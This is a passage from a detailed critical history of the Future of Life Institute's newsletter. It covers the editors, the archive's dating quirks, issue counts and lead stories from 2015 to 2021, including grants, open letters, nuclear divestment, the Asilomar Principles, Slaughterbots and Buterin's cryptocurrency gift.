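# The Future of Life Institute's monthly newsletter, 2015 to 2025

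## The newsletter, its editors and its archive

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). Five people founded it in March 2014: its president, the physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; the physicist Anthony Aguirre; the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna; and Meia Chita-Tegmark. It held a launch event at MIT on 24 May, according to the *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. FLI makes grants, runs educational outreach and presses for better policy at the United Nations, in Washington and in the European Union, according to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. Its four original concerns were AI, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change. The FLI website still has a category for each, and in May 2026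 it listed 374 items under AI, 107 under nuclear, 78 under climate and environment and 47 under biotech.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sends an email newsletter and keeps copies of it online. The oldest copy is from November 2014, and the newsletter continues in 2026, with a 5 November edition headed "What Anthropic's IPO reveals". In this report, an issue means one mailing as preserved in the online archive. Because FLI writes the issues itself, they are a valuable but partial record of what it chose to tell its supporters at the time.

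Several terms recur in the newsletter. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, a definition that closely follows Gilgallon (2021) in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*. FLI's wording varies, and Eryk (2021), in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, wrote instead of the permanent collapse of civilisation or extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human deciding each attack. Yelizarova (2020), in *FLI August, 2020 Newsletter*, distinguished them from the many semi-autonomous weapons already in use, which keep a communication link to a human who approves or makes decisions.

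From 2021 the newsletter uses legal terms as well as terms about risk. The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. General-purpose AI is the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks; the Future of Life Institute's *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* (2022) gave GPT-3, a text model, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, as examples. The Future of Life Award is a prize FLI has given since 2017 to people who helped avert a catastrophe and received little honour for it. The pause letter is FLI's open letter of March 2023 asking for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The AI Safety Index is FLI's report card grading leading AI companies on safety, first published in December 2024.

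### How an issue is built

The first issues were short. *November 2014 Newsletter* (Galef, 2014) consisted entirely of bullet points under three headings, "In the News", "Projects and Events" and "Other Updates". Most of the bullets pointed to other people's work: a *Financial Times* article, a conversation on the website Edge, a report from colleagues in Oxford on a biosecurity meeting. The items about FLI's own activity were an essay contest run with a partner, a talk by an adviser and a request to follow its social media accounts. The January 2015 issue kept the same three headings.

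By November 2017 the newsletter had become a digest of FLI's work, with a podcast, popular articles from the website, a list of where staff had spoken, press quotations and job adverts from partner groups. Some press items were included only because they named FLI. The *FLI January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) quoted a notice about Peter Asaro, a scholar of military robotics who had become a finalist for a technology award, and the passage mentioned his $116,000 grant from FLI. Such issues are good evidence of how busy FLI was but weaker evidence of what it thought most important, since a talk and a treaty could get much the same treatment.

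The newsletter's present form dates from a redesign in autumn 2022. *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* (Akhil, 2022) opened with a subscriber count, an estimated reading time of four minutes and a list of contents. The main stories came next, followed by policy updates, FLI's own news, new research with a note on why it mattered, reading suggestions, an episode from history and a chart. Issues from 2024 and 2025 follow the same general plan of FLI's work, policy and research. In autumn 2026, the Future of Life Institute still promised subscribers those parts, along with recommended reading and data.

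The newsletter's new layout may reflect a change in FLI's priorities. In September and October 2022 the policy updates had four subheadings, one for each of FLI's original concerns. The issue on reactions to the pause letter (Jones, 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*) had only two, AI policy and nuclear security. Biotechnology appeared only in a reading suggestion about dangerous pathogens, and climate change did not appear at all. That issue may have been unusual because the month was busy, but FLI's current description of the policy section divides it by place (the US, the EU and international institutions) and no longer by type of risk, which suits an organisation that tracks legislation on one technology in several places.

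FLI has also moved some subjects to other publications. It now publishes separate newsletters on autonomous weapons and on AI global governance, as well as the EU AI Act Newsletter and a column on AI policy by Mark Brakel. A subject that appears less often in the monthly newsletter may therefore be getting more of FLI's attention than before.

### Who signed it, and under what titles

Jesse Galef's name is on the November 2014 issue. Ariel Conn was writing for FLI's website by January 2016, when it published a post under her name on North Korea's nuclear test. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supported FLI, wrote in 2016 that FLI had recently hired a staffer to curate and write news. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI September, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) carries only the name "admin", so it is not evidence that Conn wrote that year's issues. It also suggests that the name on a page is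 that of the account that uploaded it, which may not be the writer's.

Revathi Kumar signed issues from at least June 2017 to June 2020, the longest run before Maggie Munro's. Anna Yelizarova signed the August and September 2020 issues. Georgiana Gilgallon signed most of the 2021 issues, though the summer issue carries only the name "Eryk". The Future of Life Institute lists Will Jones as author from December 2021 through the August 2022 issue, and again for two issues in spring 2023. Akhil signed the September 2022 issue, and the October issue was posted under the name "admin".

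Maggie Munro probably took over the newsletter in the summer of 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates her staff page 21 June 2023, two weeks before the next issue. The institute's biography, *Maggie Munro*, describes her as a communications strategist who manages the monthly newsletter and who worked in American politics before joining FLI. She was still listed as the newsletter's author in 2026.

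The titles changed more slowly than the names. For years they gave only the organisation's name and the month, as in "FLI May, 2017 Newsletter". The September 2022 issue was the first to add a headline after the month, about a grants programme on nuclear war. The newsletter dropped the month in March 2023, with "Future of Life Institute Newsletter: Pause Giant AI Experiments!", and the organisation's name during 2025, leaving headlines such as "AI at the Vatican".

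The current archive is not a reliable guide to when that last step happened, because FLI has retitled some 2025 issues. In August 2025, the sidebar next to Galef's old issue still listed the 3 July issue as "Future of Life Institute Newsletter: Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation", but the landing page now shows only the headline. The 31 May issue also lost its prefix. The issue posted on 1 August already had no prefix that month, so the practice probably changed then.

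### Counting the issues

FLI calls the newsletter monthly. The table counts the newsletter's own issues by their posting date in the archive, which can be months after the period they cover.

| Year of posting | Issues | Irregularities |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5 | Some appear twice in the full listing |
| 2016 | 8 | Three share the date 14 October |
| 2017 | at least 10 | |
| 2018 | 12 | June's issue went up after July's |
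| 2019 | 12 | |
| 2020 | 9 | Five share the date 15 July; none after 5 September |
| 2021 | 13 | Includes a special issue on a short film about autonomous weapons |
| 2022 | 12 | |
| 2023 | 11 | April's issue carries the date 31 March |
| 2024 | 12 | |
| 2025 | 12 | |

The newsletter was therefore not monthly in 2015, but it was in 2024 and 2025. The figures add up to 116 issues. Adding the November 2014 issue and the four that FLI posted in 2026 up to 1 May brings the total to 121, while the newsletter category on FLI's site had 123 in May 2026. The table leaves out September and October 2017, and the issues for those months would account for the difference if both exist.

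Counting from the full listing gives a different total because FLI files the newsletters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a separate nonprofit that works on AI risk, among its own. The FLI listing for 2015 and early 2016 and its continuation to April 2017 together contain 19 MIRI newsletters. For 2016, MIRI has twelve entries and FLI has eight, so counting every entry would more than double FLI's output in a year when its newsletter was far from monthly.

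The posting dates are often unreliable. The issues for July, August and September 2016 are all dated 14 October. Every issue from February to June 2020 is dated 15 July, although accurate dates would be most useful for those first months of the pandemic. These look like days when somebody uploaded a backlog. *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) supports this. It is dated 10 December but invites applications for fellowships due on 29 October, so the Future of Life Institute (FLI) probably emailed it before then. The month in the title is usually a better guide, but it can also fail. The text of *FLI January, 2020 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2020) has the heading "January, 2019".

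FLI also dates one issue from spring 2023 too early. It gives the date 31 March both to the issue that announced the pause letter and to the one headed "Don't Look Up!". The second is evidently the April issue, since it describes how European lawmakers, standards bodies and a US Senate subcommittee had responded to the letter, and its historical item marks an anniversary on 9 April. A reader relying on the posting date would think the political reaction was almost instantaneous.

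The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists no newsletters between 5 September 2020 and 25 January 2021. It is unclear whether FLI stopped sending the newsletter or failed to upload it. The *FLI January 2021 Newsletter* (2021) covers part of the gap with Tegmark's opening review of 2020 and a report on the 9 December award ceremony. Because the review was written afterwards, it leaves out whatever had come to nothing by January, which four monthly issues might have recorded.

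Subscriber numbers need similar care. Akhil's September 2022 page gives 24,000+ in the greeting, 20,000+ in a box below the text and 70,000+ at the foot. Only the greeting is part of the issue itself. FLI's website adds the same sign-up notes to old and new pages, so the page for Galef's November 2014 issue, from when FLI was eight months old, has one invitation to join 20,000 people and another to join 40,000. The dated figures show modest growth, from 24,000+ in autumn 2022 to 27,000+ in Jones's issue after the pause letter. For 2026, the landing page gives both 40,000+ and 70,000+, and FLI does not explain the difference.

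### Sorting the lead items

The lead item, the first story in an issue, is a rough sign of FLI's priorities that month. The lead items in each period fall into five groups: AI research and conferences, AI law and campaigns, autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons, and other. An item's group depends on its subject, whatever form the story takes. A grant for research on nuclear war goes under nuclear weapons, and a call for a treaty on autonomous weapons goes under autonomous weapons rather than AI law and campaigns. Each period's tally comes with the number of issues opened for this report.

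Of sixteen issues consulted from 2014 to 2023, four led with nuclear weapons: Kumar's *FLI June, 2017 Newsletter*, Kumar's *FLI July, 2017 Newsletter* and the issues of September and October 2022. Three led with AI research, those of September 2016 and October 2021 and Kumar's *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter*, which announced a second round of AI safety grants. Two led with autonomous weapons, Kumar's *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter* and Yelizarova's of August 2020, and two with AI law and campaigns, in summer 2021 and April 2023. The other five led with an essay contest, Tegmark's review of the year, a podcast on personal identity, a $25 million grants programme for existential risk in general, and a climate podcast in Yelizarova's *FLI September, 2020 Newsletter*. These sixteen are fewer than one in five of the issues FLI posted in those years and are not a random sample, so the tally cannot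 show a trend.

Sorting by headline would be quicker and, for issues since 2022, would often give the same result, but the headline doesn't always refer to the lead item. The April 2023 issue takes its title, "Don't Look Up!", from a magazine article by Tegmark that appears well down the page, under FLI's own updates, while the lead item is about the pause letter. An item's position is also weaker evidence of its importance in the older issues. When Galef put an essay contest at the top of a page of bullet points, he may have been ranking the month's news, or he may have listed the items in no particular order.

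## 2015 to 2019: research grants, open letters and nuclear weapons

### 2015: a conference, a donation and open letters

FLI held its first conference from 2 to 5 January 2015 in Puerto Rico, bringing together AI researchers, business leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics. At the end, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, announced a $10 million donation for research on keeping AI beneficial. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) led with an open letter calling for timely research to make AI more robust and beneficial, followed by Musk's donation and, further down, the conference.

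In her review of the year, *2015*, Conn (2015) wrote that about 80 people attended the conference. She said that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, and that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end. FLI had chosen the guests, so their agreement is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The thousands of signatures that followed are somewhat better evidence.

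Nearly 300 research teams applied for the money, and on 1 July FLI named 37 that would share $7 million. The Future of Life Institute (2015) led its summer issue with the news, writing that it "planned" to award that sum, but FLI's later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a lower figure of $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy, which co-funded the round, explained that FLI had $6 million available, which would have meant rejecting a number of promising proposals. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI that it planned to add at least $1 million.

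The next item in the summer issue was an open letter calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons. AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented it at the field's main international conference in Buenos Aires. By the end of the year, over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and over 17,000 other people had signed it. Two years later the newsletter gave only a combined total of more than 20,000 "AI/Robotics researchers and others", so readers could not see that roughly 85% of them came from outside the field. Also in 2015, a group of economists and business leaders published a letter on AI's economic effects, with specific policy suggestions. FLI publicised that letter, but Erik Brynjolfsson, one of FLI's scientific advisers, led the work.

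In October FLI relaunched its website to cover biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change as well as AI. *FLI November Newsletter* (Conn, 2015) covered the new site first and nuclear weapons second. FLI was supporting research into who invests in the companies that make new nuclear weapons systems, and had partnered with Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign that publishes lists of these investors. FLI reasoned that companies arguably build some of these systems more for profit than for national security, that the systems might make an accidental war more likely, and that naming the investors would stigmatize the business.

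### 2016: nuclear weapons take the lead

The first three issues of 2016 all led with nuclear weapons. *FLI March, 2016 Newsletter* opened with a timeline of close calls that could have started a war by accident. *FLI Spring Newsletter 2016* opened with the launch of a divestment campaign, which called on investors to sell their holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. *US Mayors Commend Nuclear Divestment and Other FLI Highlights*, posted on 9 July, opened with praise for that campaign. *FLI October, 2016 Newsletter* also led with nuclear weapons, promoting an app that let people choose other uses for the $1 trillion the United States planned to spend on upgrading its arsenal.

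FLI's budget for the year looked quite different. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support* estimates the cost of the divestment campaign at about $100,000 over a year, half of it for research on companies and most of the rest for part-time student organisers. FLI expected its next AI safety conference alone to cost at least $150,000, and its AI grantees were sharing more than $6 million. The difference is partly because a campaign produces news every month, while a research grant is announced once and takes a long time to produce results.

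Those results began to reach readers during the year. The March issue reported talks by grantees at a workshop on AI ethics and safety in Phoenix. *FLI July, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) led with a congressional dispute over ExxonMobil and climate science, but also announced that writers from the website Futurism would interview AI safety researchers, starting with Vincent Conitzer on whether programmers can give a machine morals. *FLI August, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) led with a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and included a podcast with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, on his paper about concrete safety problems. The September issue led with the grantees. It reported 45 scientific publications and featured David Parkes, who was studying how to align incentives so that AI systems act in ways that benefit society as well as themselves. *FLI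 November, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) led with two grantees, Peter Asaro and Heather Roff, on who is liable when an autonomous weapon goes wrong.

Counts of papers and meetings measure how active the grantees were, not whether AI became safer. Open Philanthropy later reported similar totals, 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, but it took them from FLI, so they are not an independent check. It believed the grants had drawn researchers from neighbouring fields towards AI safety and made the subject more respectable, but was uncertain how large those benefits had been.

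### The Cambridge pension fund

The spring issue reported the divestment campaign's first success. At a conference at MIT on 2 April, Mayor Denise Simmons had announced that Cambridge, Massachusetts "would divest its $1 billion pension fund from companies producing nuclear weapons".

The city council had voted for something weaker, an order that left the decision to sell with the board of the city's retirement system. Tegmark (2016), in *Hawking Says ‘Don’t Bank on the Bomb’ and Cambridge Votes to Divest*, printed the order in full as a model for other towns. In it, the council went on record as opposing such investments and asked the city manager to organise an informational forum on divestment, work with the board "to ensure divestment", and report back.

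Tegmark described the vote more accurately in the MIT Faculty Newsletter (2016), where he wrote that the council had voted "to recommend divesting". His headline on FLI's website, that Cambridge had voted to divest $1 billion from nuclear weapons, overstated both the decision and the amount. The whole fund was worth $1 billion, and only part of it can have been invested in companies connected with nuclear weapons.

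By July FLI was stating the claim more firmly. It captioned a photograph of Simmons with the words "the city's $1 billion divestment", and it quoted a resolution in which the United States Conference of Mayors commended Cambridge for "unanimously deciding" to divest. The mayors were describing the same vote and overstated it in the same way, so their resolution doesn't independently confirm FLI's claim.

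It is unclear whether the fund ever sold anything. In January 2018 Lucas Perry, who had led FLI's work on the campaign, spoke at a "Don't Bank on the Bomb" forum in Cambridge about how individuals and institutions could divest, according to Kumar (2019), in *FLI December, 2018 Newsletter*. This may have been the forum that the council had requested 21 months earlier. In her review of 2018, Kumar also promoted a new FLI guide to nuclear divestment, but she did not mention a completed sale by a city pension fund, which would have been the obvious example.

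### 2017: principles, a treaty and a film

FLI held its second AI conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, California. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) led with the resulting Asilomar AI Principles, which the organisers drew up after small groups discussed what everyone there could agree on. The 23 principles cover research, ethics and longer-term issues. For example, researchers and developers should foster a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency, and humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. The principles contain no means of enforcement, and FLI hoped only that they would provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals".

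In summer the newsletter returned to nuclear weapons. FLI had organised an open letter supporting United Nations negotiations on a ban, and by June over 3,700 scientists from 100 countries had signed. Kumar reported that FLI had shown delegates a five-minute video at the start of the second round of talks. It featured former US defense secretary William Perry, nuclear weapons specialists and four Nobel laureates who worked in neuroscience and biology. Conn and Lucas Perry attended the talks with a poster listing every signatory.

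States at the UN adopted the treaty in July by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. Kumar reported the figures correctly and quoted both a campaigner's hope that the vote marked "the beginning of the end of the nuclear age" and William Perry's warning that the treaty would not have the power to eliminate existing weapons. She left out that no nuclear-armed state had taken part in the negotiations. Without that fact, a reader could easily mistake the result for near-universal agreement. The margin was so wide largely because the governments most opposed to a ban had stayed away.

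Autonomous weapons were the lead story in August and again in November, when the newsletter featured "Slaughterbots", a short fictional film in which cheap autonomous weapons carry out mass killings. Kumar (2017), in *FLI November, 2017 Newsletter*, reported that Russell had presented the film in Geneva at an event during a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments discuss whether to restrict such weapons. She asked readers to share the film, sign the 2015 letter, write to their elected representatives and support the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

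The same issue contains two different accounts of how near the danger was. In the lead item, Russell warned that the technology in the film already existed. Further down, the newsletter quoted CNN as saying that such atrocities "aren't possible today" but would become possible. Both can be true if the parts exist and nobody has yet combined them at that scale, but the lead item includes only the more alarming account.

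Kumar also credited the film to a coalition of researchers and advocacy groups, and identified FLI as the group that released it only in press quotations further down. A year later, though, FLI called it "our Slaughterbots video" and estimated that it had 70 million views. FLI released a sequel in 2021.

FLI also gave its first Future of Life Award in 2017. According to EA Forum, the recipient was Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. The newsletter's November 2015 issue had already linked to an article by Chita-Tegmark about how he prevented a nuclear apocalypse.

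### 2018: a pledge, ten grants and a "new law"

The 2015 letter had asked for an international ban on autonomous weapons. In July 2018 FLI asked companies and individuals who might build lethal autonomous weapons to promise not to take part in or support their development, manufacture, trade or use. Google DeepMind and Musk both signed.

The number of signatories depends on the date of the source. At the launch on 18 July, Future Timeline's *Leading AI companies and researchers pledge to not develop lethal autonomous weapons* (2018) reported more than 2,400 people and over 160 organisations. Kumar's *FLI July, 2018 Newsletter* (2018), posted on 4 August, gave 2,800 people and over 220 organisations. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) gave the year's final figures as 3,187 and 244. These figures are all probably right for their dates, and they show that most people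 and organisations signed within about two weeks.

The July issue also named the winners of the second round of AI safety grants, this time for research on AGI. FLI received 181 applications asking for a total of $47 million and chose ten teams to share $2 million from Musk. About one applicant in 18 succeeded, compared with about one in eight in 2015. The two largest grants, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe's programme on the governance of AI and to Marcus Hutter's mathematical study of how to control a universal AI. The smallest, $78,289, paid for James Miller's work on utility functions, which describe an agent's goals as numbers to maximise.

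The July newsletter listed these grants third, after the pledge and a podcast about killer robots, although three-quarters of the $3 million FLI spent that year went to AI research. FLI wrote in its annual report that AI safety "is always our top priority".

The diplomatic campaign against autonomous weapons did not go well. Future of Life Institute's *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter* (2018) acknowledged the slow pace, reporting that governments had met in Geneva to discuss, in effect, "the future of their discussions". The CCW acts only by consensus, so a few states could block a decision that most others wanted. In February 2019 Tegmark wrote in the annual report that the effort had "collapsed". The December 2018 issue, however, had the theme of hope, and Kumar's review of the year mentioned only FLI's statement at the UN and its influence on a European Parliament resolution supporting a ban.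 Readers who did not also see the annual report would have had too favourable a picture of the campaign.

The same December issue wrongly describes a resolution as a law. Kumar wrote that California had adopted legislation supporting the Asilomar Principles and that Assemblyman Kevin Kiley had "championed the new law". The document, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), is an Assembly Concurrent Resolution, ACR 215, that expresses the legislature's support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. Such a resolution records the opinion of both houses, does not need the governor's signature and is not legally binding. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) gives dates for the resolution's passage through the Assembly and the Senate, but none for any action by the governor.

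FLI described the measure correctly at first. Its *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), published the day after the Senate vote, referred only to "ACR 215" and to an endorsement. The annual report repeats the sentence almost word for word but adds "the new law". FLI had worked with Kiley on the text and one of its staff had testified to a state Senate committee, so it was well placed to know what the measure was. The mistake was probably careless editing, but it made FLI's influence on legislation look greater than it was. The California Assembly later considered a "virtually identical" measure, which again only expressed support.

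FLI gave the second Future of Life Award that September to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false. He had died the year before. His daughter collected the $50,000 prize in New York, and his son missed the ceremony because the United States refused him a visa.

### 2019: AGI, biological weapons and podcasts

FLI returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for a conference on AGI. Kumar (2019), in *FLI January, 2019 Newsletter*, explained that FLI wanted to look further ahead because many groups were now working on the safety of present and near-future AI. A two-day technical workshop came first, followed by two and a half days on the wider future of AGI.

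The 2015 conference had produced a research agenda and the 2017 conference had produced the Asilomar Principles, but Kumar named no comparable document from this one. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019), from a research centre on existential risk in Cambridge, England, credited the meeting with shaping the next two years' agenda for people working on AI risk. That claim was mostly a hope, since the two years had not yet passed and two of the centre's researchers had given keynote talks at the meeting.

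In April the newsletter led with biological weapons. Kumar (2019), in *FLI April, 2019 Newsletter*, profiled Matthew Meselson, winner of the third Future of Life Award. On a visit to a US Army site, Meselson learned that the United States was making anthrax because biological weapons were cheaper than nuclear ones. He thought this illogical, since America's enemies could also make cheaper weapons of mass destruction more easily. A paper of his reached President Nixon through Henry Kissinger, and by the end of 1969 Nixon had renounced biological weapons. Meselson then pressed for the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Kumar wrote that Meselson and his colleagues had wanted a treaty with a system of verification, but didn't mention that the convention had none.

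By then podcasts took up much of each issue. FLI's first, in late 2015, was about the Paris climate agreement, but in July 2016 FLI still described itself as "considering a leap into podcasting". It tried out an episode on whether an earthquake could set off a global catastrophe. In 2018 it produced 20 episodes, which drew 83,000 listens, nearly three times as many as in 2017. Kumar (2020), in *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter*, listed three series: the general FLI podcast; one by Lucas Perry on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want); and "Not Cool", for which Conn interviewed more than 30 experts on climate change.

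That issue led with a conversation between Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Its list of 2019 highlights included the AGI conference, a new video against autonomous weapons and Meselson's award, but nuclear weapons appeared only as a podcast topic. The previous year's list had included Petrov's award and the divestment guide.

### The lead items

The table sorts the lead items of 23 issues, roughly half of the issues for 2015 to 2019, by subject and by the year each issue covers. It includes all eight issues posted in 2016, but only two for 2018 and three for 2019.

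| Year | AI research and conferences | AI law and campaigns | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear weapons | Other | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2016 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2017 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 2018 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 23 |

The figures for 2016 are the most reliable, and nuclear weapons led half of that year's issues. The zeros for nuclear weapons in 2018 and 2019 are much less reliable because about 19 more issues from those years could change them, although the December 2019 highlights also had less on nuclear weapons. Some items could also go in a different column. The November 2016 story about liability for autonomous weapons was partly a report on FLI's own grantees, and counting it as research would raise that total to eight.

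None of the 23 issues led with AI law. FLI worked on legislation in these years, most directly in California, but the California resolution appeared below the weapons pledge and the research grants in the December 2018 issue.

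## 2020 to 2022: the pandemic, new money and the EU AI Act

### 2020: the pandemic as a warning

FLI used the COVID-19 pandemic as a new example in its long-standing argument about catastrophic risk. Kumar (2020) opened the *FLI April, 2020 Newsletter* by asking what the disease could teach people about such risks. She wrote that researchers had expected a pandemic and that slow governments had made the damage much worse. FLI had asked specialists in risk management, medicine, biology and engineering the same question and published their answers on its website. The lesson applied as much to other disasters as to the next virus. Tallinn, for example, warned that there would be more "species-wide emergencies" and that it was myopic to dismiss "tail risks", meaning very unlikely but very damaging events.

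The three people Kumar quoted may have given sound advice, but they were less independent of FLI than a new reader would have assumed. She introduced Tallinn as a co-founder of Skype without mentioning that he had also co-founded FLI. Clarissa Rios Rojas worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had also co-founded, and Stuart Russell was a long-standing ally of FLI.

FLI also worked with the actor Stephen Fry on "This $8 Trillion Coronavirus Mistake Could Kill 100%", a video introducing existential risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Lucas Perry said in the FLI podcast *Max Tegmark and the FLI Team on 2020 and Existential Risk Reduction* (2021) that the video had about a million views.

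Neither the April nor the May issue had a section on government policy. *FLI May, 2020 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2020) led with a podcast on global priorities with the writer Sam Harris, then asked readers to help find the next winner of the Future of Life Award. FLI offered $3,000 to whoever first nominated the winner, $1,500 to the person who had invited the nominator, $750 to the person before that, and so on, halving each time, so the payments could never total more than $6,000.

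FLI took the idea from an MIT team that had won a 2009 contest to find ten red balloons around the United States. The scheme rewards people for passing a message on even if they know no suitable candidate, which makes sense in a search for someone almost nobody has heard of. FLI seems to have dropped these rewards later, since Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI November 2021 Newsletter*, offered only the nominator's $3,000.

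### The smallpox award and the first policy reports

The 2020 award went to William Foege, an American epidemiologist, and Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet virologist, for their part in eradicating smallpox. Zhdanov had helped persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to work together against the disease during the Cold War. Foege, at the US Centers for Disease Control, had developed a strategy of finding and containing outbreaks. They shared $100,000, and Zhdanov's two sons accepted his half because he had died in 1987. The archive's first account of the award is in the January 2021 issue, which put the number of lives saved at 200 million.

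FLI chose the winners partly for what they could teach people about COVID-19. David Nicholson, who ran the search, said on FLI's podcast that eradicating smallpox had required cooperation between states and public trust in health experts, and that such trust was now scarce. On the same podcast, Tegmark mistakenly said that smallpox had killed 15 million people in 1967, the year he was born. About two million people died of it that year, and 15 million is the World Health Organization's estimate of the number of cases.

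The "Policy & Advocacy Efforts" section of the January issue began with the award, then covered the National AI Initiative Act, a US law that FLI had supported throughout 2020. FLI reported that the Act authorised nearly $6.5 billion for AI research and development over five years. It also authorised $390 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), partly for a framework for managing risks from AI. The Act only permitted this spending, and Congress still had to provide the money in separate bills. At the United Nations, FLI had worked with Finland, France and two UN bodies on recommendations about AI, including that machines should not make life-and-death decisions.

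FLI's work on European law got half a sentence, though it mattered more in the long run. In early 2020 the European Commission had asked for comments on a White Paper about regulating AI. Jared Brown, who handled FLI's relations with governments, explained on the podcast that FLI had concentrated on systems that keep learning from their users after they go on sale. Such a system will soon change after a regulator tests it, so FLI suggested rules on liability and enforcement after a product reaches the market. Brown thought that European policymakers had received the comments well. Tegmark, opening the January issue, wrote without giving examples that FLI's advice to the US, the EU and others had brought "a series of high-value successes".

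### 2021: Buterin's gift

In June 2021 FLI announced a $25 million programme of grants for reducing existential risk. Gilgallon thanked Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the "Shiba Inu community". Shiba Inu is a token that began as a joke. Its makers had sent Buterin a huge share of the supply without being asked, which is why FLI thanked its other holders.

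The gift was about 26 times the size of the programme. ProPublica's copies of FLI's tax filings show contributions of $670.5 million in 2021, up from $0.5 million in 2020. Bordelon (2024) reported in *AI apocalypse*, for *Politico*, that a single cryptocurrency donor gave $660 million. FLI could not spend all of that, because it lost $123.6 million on sales of assets in 2021 and another $90 million in 2022. The tokens had probably fallen in value by the time FLI sold them.

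Neither Gilgallon's June issue nor any of the ten later issues consulted from 2021 and 2022 gave the size of the gift. The press had reported Buterin's parallel donation to COVID-19 relief in India almost at once. In *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021) estimated that it was worth $1.2 billion. In March 2024, nearly three years after the gift, Bordelon still described FLI's money as "previously unreported". In *Finances*, the Future of Life Institute now calls the gift "widely-reported" and explains that part of it serves as an endowment.

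Most of the money had left FLI's own accounts by the end of 2022. FLI recorded expenses of $379 million that year, of which only about $2 million was pay, and ended the year with net assets of $11.6 million. It must have passed on most of the rest as grants or transfers. Any large endowment is therefore probably held by a separate organisation, and FLI's later filings show Tegmark drawing his pay from a related one. The 2022 issues reported new fellowships and a $3 million grants programme but did not mention these far larger sums.

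Through the programme, the Future of Life Institute wanted to fund work that reduced existential risk directly, such as research on aligning AI with human interests, and work that helped countries cooperate. It planned "Shiba Inu Grants" for projects and "Buterin Fellowships" for people. In its announcement, the institute wrote that the pandemic had shown "that our civilization is fragile".

The fellowships came first, in October, when Gilgallon invited PhD students and postdoctoral researchers to apply for funding to study how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how to prevent one. Jones (2022) reported in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* that almost 100 people from 18 countries applied, and that 25 outside academics chose eight PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher. Students would get a stipend of up to $40,000 a year for five years and the postdoctoral researcher $80,000 a year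 for up to three, with $10,000 a year each for research costs. The total for all nine comes to roughly $2.3 million, excluding tuition. Although FLI had set no geographical limits, five of the nine were going to the University of California, Berkeley.

The 2021 Future of Life Award went to Joseph Farman, Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen for helping to save the ozone layer. Solomon had studied the atmosphere above the Antarctic, and Andersen had worked on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. Tallinn paid for the prizes.

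### "Slaughterbots" again

FLI released "Slaughterbots – if human: kill()", a sequel to its film about autonomous weapons, on 30 November 2021 (Future of Life Institute, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts*, 2021). In the sequel, the weapons have spread from armies to anyone who wants to attack a particular person or group. Jones's *Special Newsletter* (2021) announced the film as released "today", so FLI must have sent that issue about two weeks before its posting date of 13 December.

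Unlike the 2017 film, the sequel came with a specific proposal, a new treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted such a treaty, and FLI asked readers to sign an Amnesty International petition for one. Jones also answered critics who had called the first film unrealistic, writing that such weapons had since "been used on the battlefield". The evidence was weaker than this wording suggests. Eryk had cited a UN report that forces in Libya used autonomous weapons to kill opposing soldiers in 2020, but the report did not establish that any weapon had killed someone while operating without human control.

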